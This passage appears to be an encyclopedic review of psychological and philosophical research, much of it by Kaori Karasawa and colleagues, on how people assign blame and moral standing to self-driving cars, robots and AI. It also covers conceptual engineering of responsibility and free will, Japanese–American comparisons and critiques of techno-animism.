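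In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) report seven experiments with 2,668 participants, including people in China and South Korea. They compared three people who were not driving when a vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way: the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants held both users of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, even though they did not think those users had more control. This may be because an ordinary taxi has a driver to blame, whereas the user is the nearest person to blame when no human is driving.

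A survey at a mock trial in Japan produced a similar result. The philosopher Kazuya Matsuura of Toyo University led a project on responsibility for autonomous machines. In fiscal 2018, the project staged a trial based on a video of a self-driving car accident and then surveyed the audience. According to its final report, *自律機械と市民をつなぐ責任概念の策定*, members of the public often named the maker or the occupant as responsible and seldom thought of the machine, even though it had been driving. The report contrasts this with lawyers' discussions about giving machines rights and responsibilities. It gives no figures, and people who attend an event about the law of self-driving cars are not very typical of the public. Still, the answers fit Tanibe and Karasawa's claim that the public looks for a human or a company to hold responsible.

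### Whether a mind in the AI takes blame off the company

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) seems to contradict their conclusion. Joo argues that seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more and the company less, which could make the AI a convenient scapegoat. Her stories were based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas.

In her first study, 180 participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8 per cent on average and the company about 35. Participants gave the AI about 4 percentage points more, and the company about 3 fewer, for each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI on a seven-point scale.

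Her second study varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some participants read about an AI that allocated vaccines, while others read about the same AI described as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked coffee and had a dog. This time they rated each party's blame separately, with no fixed total. Describing the AI as a man raised its blame from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale but did not lower the company's, which went from 5.63 to 6.04, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = .08).

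The shift reappeared in the third study, in which Joo again asked participants to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from about 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from about 29 to 23. Both differences were only just significant on one-tailed tests, which count a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant on the more usual two-tailed tests.

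How participants had to answer explains much of the disagreement. When shares must add up to 100, every point given to the AI comes from another party. Tanibe and Karasawa let participants rate each party freely, as Joo did in her second study, and with free ratings neither found that blaming the AI reduced blame for the company. Joo urges caution because the result depended on the measure. Free ratings suit the question of whether people excuse the company. Fixed shares may be closer to how a court divides damages among several defendants, where a likeable AI could conceivably reduce the amount its maker has to pay.

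### When nobody knows whose fault it was

In all these stories the AI had clearly done something, but Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied a failure for which the participant might be to blame. They analysed data from 48 Japanese adults in their twenties, who each played a money game against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything.

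The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, and programmed each partner's choices so that nobody could reach that total. Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the poor result and were responsible for it. The main measure was the partner's rating minus the participant's own.

The more agency participants saw in the robot, the less they held it responsible compared with themselves (r = −.43). Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey would suggest the opposite, but it asked about characters who were already known to have caused a death. In this study, it was unclear who had caused the failure. Planning and memory, which count as agency, also help someone play well, so a participant who thought the robot was clever could conclude that the mistake was probably their own. Kawai and colleagues add that Japanese people tend to attribute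 failure to themselves, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

By contrast, participants who attributed more experience (the ability to feel) to the robot held it more responsible (r = .34). The study found no consistent link of either kind for the computer. In Joo's first study, perceived experience also predicted blame for the AI more strongly than perceived agency did (about 4 percentage points per scale point, compared with 1).

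This fits poorly with the idea that agency brings blame and experience brings protection. Kawai and colleagues think people may have seen the robot with feelings as acting selfishly out of emotion. Joo argues that understanding what you have done to others requires some capacity to feel. Tanibe and Karasawa's remark about pain suggests another possibility. If holding someone responsible means being ready to make them suffer for what they did, it makes little sense to hold responsible something that cannot suffer.

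### How responsible different machines seem

The figures also depend on which machine people judge. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency as well as moral standing, asking how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The Tesla self-driving car scored 55 out of 100, the highest of the AI systems and about the same as a chimpanzee. Roomba scored 23 and an adult human 94.

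Ladak's participants rated each entity by itself, without a particular accident or a list of other culprits, which may help explain why their score of 55 is so much higher than the 8 per cent that Joo's participants gave the AI. They may also have been thinking of Tesla the company. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot fully separate the AI from its owners and developers, a confusion that Tanibe and Karasawa also suspected in their own participants. After a supplementary analysis, Ladak and colleagues thought it unlikely that this explained their results.

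Perceived mind explained only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency across the AI systems, with agency and experience predicting it about equally well. Cicero, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest perceived agency but one of the lowest scores for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm a machine could do also matters, since a car can kill someone but a program that plays board games can't.

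### Companies as minds

In the same survey, people rated corporations well above every AI system for moral agency and also saw more agency in them. This may help explain why people blame the maker so much. From 2015 to 2019, Karasawa led a separate project on the minds people attribute to groups, with the psychologist Hiroyuki Yamaguchi and the philosopher Kazuhisa Todayama. The project produced *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (2019), by Tanibe, Hashimoto, Karasawa and two others. According to KAKEN's *Conceptual analysis of group mind*, the project found that people perceive groups, like individuals, in terms of agency and experience. It also found that the minds people see in organizations are linked to how they judge corporate scandals, much as with individuals.

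If so, participants may see the maker in the story of U's car as a second mind, one that can foresee accidents, decide to sell the car anyway and pay compensation afterwards. They would then be dividing blame between the AI and a party that seems much better suited to it. This is a guess, because neither the 2017 survey nor Joo's experiments measured how much agency participants saw in the company. Researchers could test it by telling the same story with either a large firm or a lone engineer as the maker, both insured for the same amount.

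## Work with philosophers and engineers on free will, culture and public acceptance

A psychologist can record that people use "responsible" both for being at fault and for having a duty to put things right. Showing whether people ought to keep one word for both requires further argument, and Karasawa has worked on such arguments with the philosopher Kazuhisa Todayama of Nagoya University.

### Conceptual engineering

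Todayama and Karasawa (2019), in *‘Gainen-Kogaku’ Sengen!* (Conceptual Engineering Manifesto), proposed "conceptual engineering", in which philosophers and social psychologists together design or revise the concepts that matter most in people's lives, to improve those lives and society. The two gave a talk on it at an international psychology congress in 2016, according to KAKEN's *Free will and moral jugdmentt*.

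The term "conceptual engineering" predates their work. In *概念工学を通じた過去の哲学の再評価* (Reassessing past philosophy through conceptual engineering), Kota Watanabe (2023) defines it most simply as evaluating, revising and implementing concepts. A concept may be unclear or have politically or morally bad effects, so a philosopher who goes straight to a hard problem may be relying on a flawed concept. One objection is that philosophers have always revised concepts. Watanabe notes that even Herman Cappelen, a leading advocate of the method, says many philosophers have thought their work included something like it.

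Todayama and Karasawa add psychologists to the discussion. The middle part of their book covers the mind, free will and the self, and pairs a social psychologist with a philosopher on each. The psychologist reviews how people understand the concept, how researchers measure or manipulate it, and how this affects judgment and behaviour. The philosopher discusses what revising the concept would require and what could go wrong in basing the revision on psychological findings.

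Kanzaki (2024), in *心の概念の概念工学としての「拡張された心理論」* (Extended mind theory as conceptual engineering of the concept of mind), replaces the familiar question of whether a person with dementia still has beliefs about things they have forgotten with the question of what our concept of mind ought to be. This leaves room for counting a smartphone that someone relies on to remember things as part of that person's mind.

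The same approach is less helpful with robots, because redefining "mind" wouldn't change whether HK-12, the household robot in the helping experiment, could feel pain. Responsibility is a better candidate for redesign because people partly create responsibilities through laws and agreements.

Uehara's (2021) review, *日本発の概念工学は実行に移せるか?* (Can conceptual engineering from Japan be put into practice?), describes the book as the first in Japan to develop the field together with psychology, and discusses whether the programme is feasible as engineering. Feasibility is a real difficulty, because nobody can change what millions of people mean by a word the way an engineer replaces a faulty part. Legislators come closest, since they can define a term in a statute, but the public may go on using it in the old way.

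### Revising the concept of responsibility

Todayama gave a talk to Japan's robotics society in 2017 on engineering the concept of a robot's responsibility. In her 2021 report on her free will grant, Karasawa explains why the concept may need revising. Traditional theories assign responsibility to whoever decides and acts autonomously. An AI that makes its own decisions but cannot take responsibility doesn't fit these theories, so she concludes that philosophers need to rebuild them.

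Kota Watanabe's three steps suggest how survey findings could help. The first is to evaluate the concept. With a human driver, the person at fault usually also owes compensation, so using one word for both causes little trouble. This may not be true of a car that learns from data.

One possible revision would reserve "fault" for people who could have foreseen and prevented the accident, and add a separate "duty to repair" that the maker or an insurance fund could bear without being blamed. The public might accept this, since participants in Tanibe and Karasawa's second car survey already drew a similar distinction.

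Putting the revision into practice would be harder. In the first car survey, people who readily anthropomorphize tended to hold the maker responsible regardless, and they might take a no-fault payment as an admission of guilt. Researchers could test this by describing the same payment to some participants as compensation for a fault and to others as routine insurance, then asking how much they blame the maker.

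Karasawa's report separates descriptive findings about what people believe from normative arguments about what they should believe. People's beliefs about free will vary and don't always fit together, so they can't all be correct. She suggests seeing the philosophical debate as an attempt to correct those beliefs and revise the concepts of freedom and responsibility. The descriptive findings don't show that this revision would be right.

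Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, led a project whose final report, *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理* (Principles for distributing legal responsibility in a multi-species society), describes an online survey in Japan and Britain about self-driving car accidents. British respondents traced the accidents to a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese respondents also named vaguer ones and assigned more blame in total. Inatani's team suspected hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that somebody should have seen it coming. They called for laws that would counteract this bias, rather than concluding that Japanese law should allow more blame.

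That may be good policy, but calling the Japanese level of blame too high assumes a standard for the right level, and a survey of blame can't provide one. Public opinion still matters to lawmakers, because a rule that most people find unjust is hard to enforce, and because in a democracy what people want is at least some reason to do it.

Psychologists can also contribute to a philosophical argument by studying what produces an intuition, rather than counting how many people share it. Suppose a man decides to shoot someone. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him shoot if he had hesitated, but he doesn't hesitate and the device never acts. Many readers feel that he is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have used such cases to argue that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. Members of Karasawa's project replied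 that the argument depends on the mental process that produces this feeling. If the feeling comes mostly from horror at the killing, for example, it is weak evidence about whether responsibility requires alternatives.

### What Japanese people mean by free will

Because responsibility traditionally rests on free will, Karasawa's project also studied what people take free will to be. She published *How do Japanese conceptualize free will?* in 2019 with the psychologist Takumi Watanabe and the philosopher Koji Ota. According to Karasawa's report, they analyzed answers that Japanese respondents wrote in their own words. The main elements were being able to act otherwise, being the one who acts, and freedom from constraint. They concluded that for Japanese people free will basically means choosing what to do in line with one's own state of mind, without being bound by anything.

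Someone who judges free will by states of mind, and thinks a car's AI has none, will deny it free will however well it drives, but can still accept that it makes decisions by itself. This might account for Karasawa's finding that judgments about AI depended more on beliefs about its algorithm than on beliefs about free will, although the report doesn't offer this explanation.

We can't tell from answers given in Japan alone whether people elsewhere mean something different. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2019), which Karasawa co-wrote with 44 others, surveyed the conditions that people in different cultures set for free will. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including our choices. If cultures disagree about whether determinism excuses a wrongdoer, the same definition of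 responsibility may seem natural in one country and perverse in another.

Karasawa's group developed a Japanese scale that asks about people's own free will separately from free will in general, because earlier work suggested that people believe in the two to different degrees. But the researchers pointed out that a scale's questions also define free will for the studies that use it. If the questions are about fate and genes, those studies are about fate and genes, even if ordinary people mean something else by the term. In 2022, Watanabe and Karasawa published another scale for the everyday concept of free will.

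The project's experiments matter for conceptual engineering because one reason to keep the concept of free will is that believing in it might make people behave better. Earlier psychologists had claimed that this belief encourages self-control and moral conduct, but Karasawa reports several experiments that found no stable direct effect. People's beliefs about what caused an act mattered more, as did what the wrongdoer did afterwards, such as apologizing or helping. In a computer game that let players retaliate, belief in fate did affect how often they attacked.

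Telling people that free will is an illusion may not simply weaken their belief in it. In another experiment, the strength of participants' belief affected how they judged cause, responsibility and blame for a wrongful act only if they had received a message denying free will. Karasawa interprets this as reactance, the tendency to push back when something one values is threatened.

She provisionally concludes that we need to keep a concept of free will, in a form consistent with science, to secure a foundation for morality. The experiments give this less support than one might hope. If believing in free will has no reliable effect on conduct, the case for keeping the concept has to rest on something else, such as its role in deciding who deserves punishment. The report does not settle whether that role is legitimate.

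### Whether the robot findings are specifically Japanese

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa ran the helping experiment with Japanese materials and no comparison country, so it cannot show whether their result is specific to Japan. Even solid evidence that Japanese people see more feeling in robots would not show this, because readers in two countries could start from different levels and still raise their ratings by the same amount after imagining that they had repaired HK-12.

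The best comparison among these studies concerns blame. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) asked participants to imagine a repairman or a robot in a coal mine who could save four miners on a runaway train by an action that would kill one other miner. Participants first said whether the action was morally permissible, then learned the decision and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

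In the first experiment, the action was to switch the train onto a side track. The researchers compared 503 people in Japan, the sample left after exclusions, with Americans from earlier studies. For the second experiment, they recruited 811 Japanese students and 518 American online workers at the same time. The action was to open a chute, which would stop the train but drop a miner to his death. The table gives the second experiment's results. Participants who "rejected the robot" wrote, for example, that it was only a machine or that its designers were to blame.

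| Measure | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Permissible for the robot to open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Permissible for the repairman to open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average blame, robot and repairman together | 26.6 | 36.5 |
| Experience seen in robots (1 to 10) | 3.45 | 2.17 |
| Agency seen in robots (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 5.96 |
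| Trust in the robot (1 to 10) | 6.52 | 5.95 |

Japanese participants were more willing than Americans to judge the robot morally and saw more mind in it, but the pattern of blame was similar in both countries. Participants blamed the robot and the repairman about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2), but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3). This second gap was larger in Japan and was not significant among the Americans alone, although earlier American studies had found it.

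Komatsu and colleagues think the gap may come from sympathy for the human. People can imagine why a man would freeze when he has to kill one person to save four, but not why a robot would, so they judge the man less harshly. This fits Karasawa's account of everyday moral judgment.

The differences in perceived mind did not predict the differences between countries in rejecting the robot or in what participants thought permissible. This is evidence against the simple explanation that Japanese people judge robots differently because they see more feeling in them. The samples also differed in age and recruitment, since the Japanese participants were students who averaged 21 and took part as coursework, while the Americans averaged about 37. The agency scale was unreliable because answers to its three questions correlated only weakly with each other.

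Japanese respondents assigned less blame than Americans in Komatsu's experiment and more than the British in Inatani's survey. These results seem to conflict, but the questions were quite different. Komatsu's participants rated one agent who had faced a terrible choice, whereas Inatani's team looked at the total blame for an accident. People who spread blame widely could give each party rather little and still reach a high total. Neither result shows that the Japanese public is simply forgiving or harsh.

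The obvious next step for HK-12 is to run the same story in several countries with participants of similar ages. If ratings differed more between repairing and moving the robot in Japan than in other countries, that would be evidence that culture affects dyadic completion, but a higher average rating in every Japanese group would not be.

### The claim that animism makes Japanese people accept robots

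A popular explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots is "techno-animism", the idea that Shinto and Buddhist tradition leads Japanese people to recognize a soul in artefacts and get on well with them. The anthropologist Takuji Okuno argued that people who once felt life in insects and plants now see living things in robots. Makoto Kureha, a philosopher at Yamaguchi University who had worked in a robotics laboratory at Osaka University, made a three-part criticism of techno-animism in *日本人とロボット* (The Japanese and robots, 2022), a talk based on his 2021 article.

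He first examined whether the Japanese attitude really differs. Some evidence suggests it is more animistic. In one comparison with Britain and Ireland, Japanese respondents were more likely to agree that both living and nonliving things have life or a spirit. In another, Japanese students were more open than American students to the idea that an object can have a soul. However, these findings come from answers to direct questions, and people everywhere react to moving shapes and machines as if they were alive, without thinking about it.

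Kureha found no support for the claim that Japanese people are friendlier to robots. In a comparison of seven countries, Americans were the most positive and the Japanese were less positive than expected. Another study found that Koreans and Americans had both strong hopes and strong fears about robots, while Japanese students had neither. A third study found Japanese and European students equally positive. Komatsu's trust ratings slightly support the claim, but the groups differed by about half a point on a ten-point scale and were of very different ages.

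Kureha then rejected the historical explanation. According to the research he cites, people in Japan cleared and altered the land from prehistoric times until the modern era, leaving large areas without trees. They overcame past deforestation crises by restricting felling and planting trees, and love of nature had little to do with it. The comparison with Britain and Ireland also found that over 70 per cent of respondents, whatever their nationality or religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellow creatures.

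Finally, he doubted that animism is a good basis for living with machines. People who see a mind in a robot may still mistreat it. A study of children who abused robots found that they saw the robots as humanlike and abused them out of curiosity, for fun or because others told them to. This qualifies the helping experiment, where perceived pleasure was associated with more moral standing. Both findings can be true, since seeing a mind in a robot can make people more reluctant to harm it on average even if some children still abuse it.

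Kureha also worries that manufacturers could exploit owners by emphasizing a robot's needs and desires to sell them things nobody needs. He considers the tendency to treat robots like animals mostly harmless, but sees no reason to praise it. His criticism doesn't undermine Karasawa's findings, because none of them depends on a special Japanese soul. But it removes an easy reason for assuming that they apply only in Japan.

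### Where people resist AI

Karasawa returned to the perception of feeling in a project that ran from April 2020 to March 2024, with the philosophers Takayuki Suzuki and Koji Ota and the psychologist Mitsuhiro Ura. According to Karasawa's outline, the team aimed to find out how perceiving a capacity for pain and emotion affects moral judgment, and to ask how researchers should construct the concept of experience. The second aim extends the conceptual engineering of the 2019 book to one of the two main concepts in research on mind perception.

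Karasawa's annual report for 2022, *「感じる心」の知覚と道徳的判断* (Perceiving "feeling minds" and moral judgment), says that people seemed to resist intervention by AI and other artefacts in areas of daily life where perceiving experience appears to matter to the interaction. The report gives this result in a single sentence, without numbers or a list of the areas. Care for the elderly is a likely example, as Tanibe, Karasawa and a colleague presented work in 2019 on mind perception and the use of communication robots in care.

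If the result holds, engineers who want people to accept a care robot can either make it seem more able to feel, which may lower resistance but would encourage a belief that is probably false, or keep it to tasks where feeling matters less, such as lifting and cleaning. The finding also needs to be reconciled with the fact that many people already use chatbots for company. These users may be unusual, or people may object to AI in such roles in principle but get used to it in practice.

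Another result from the same year suggests that seeing others as able to feel does not guarantee that people will protect them. In a study of attitudes to older people during the pandemic, participants who saw them as vulnerable, and in that sense as more able to feel, tended to be more protective. This link disappeared among participants with a strong aversion to infection. Fear can evidently override protective concern, and some people also fear AI.

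Karasawa has also studied public acceptance of smart cities, which use digital technology to run urban services. She and Tadashi Kaji of the engineering company Hitachi lead a group on smart cities in a joint laboratory of the University of Tokyo and Hitachi. According to the laboratory's profile of her, University of Tokyo's *Karasawa Kaori*, the group is developing a book of case studies on what leads local communities to accept such technology. In 2022 she published a paper with Yuho Shimizu, Shin Osaki and Hashimoto on Sidewalk Toronto, a prominent plan for a high-tech district on the city's waterfront that its developer abandoned.

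The case book's stated purpose is to help acceptance grow. A developer who knows why residents object to a bad plan can use that knowledge to fix it, or equally to get it accepted as it is. The distinction in Karasawa's free will report applies here too, since evidence about what makes people accept a technology doesn't show that they should accept it.

She has taken part in philosophers' projects on related questions. KAKEN lists her as a co-investigator on a Kyoto University study of trust from 2016 to 2019, alongside Satoshi Kodama, who reviewed her 2017 book. The team combined ethical theory with a comparison of ideas of trust in Japan and other Asian countries. KAKEN also lists her as a co-investigator on *Integrated philosophical investigation into moral cognition and social cognition*, a project led by the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara whose members included Suzuki and Ota.
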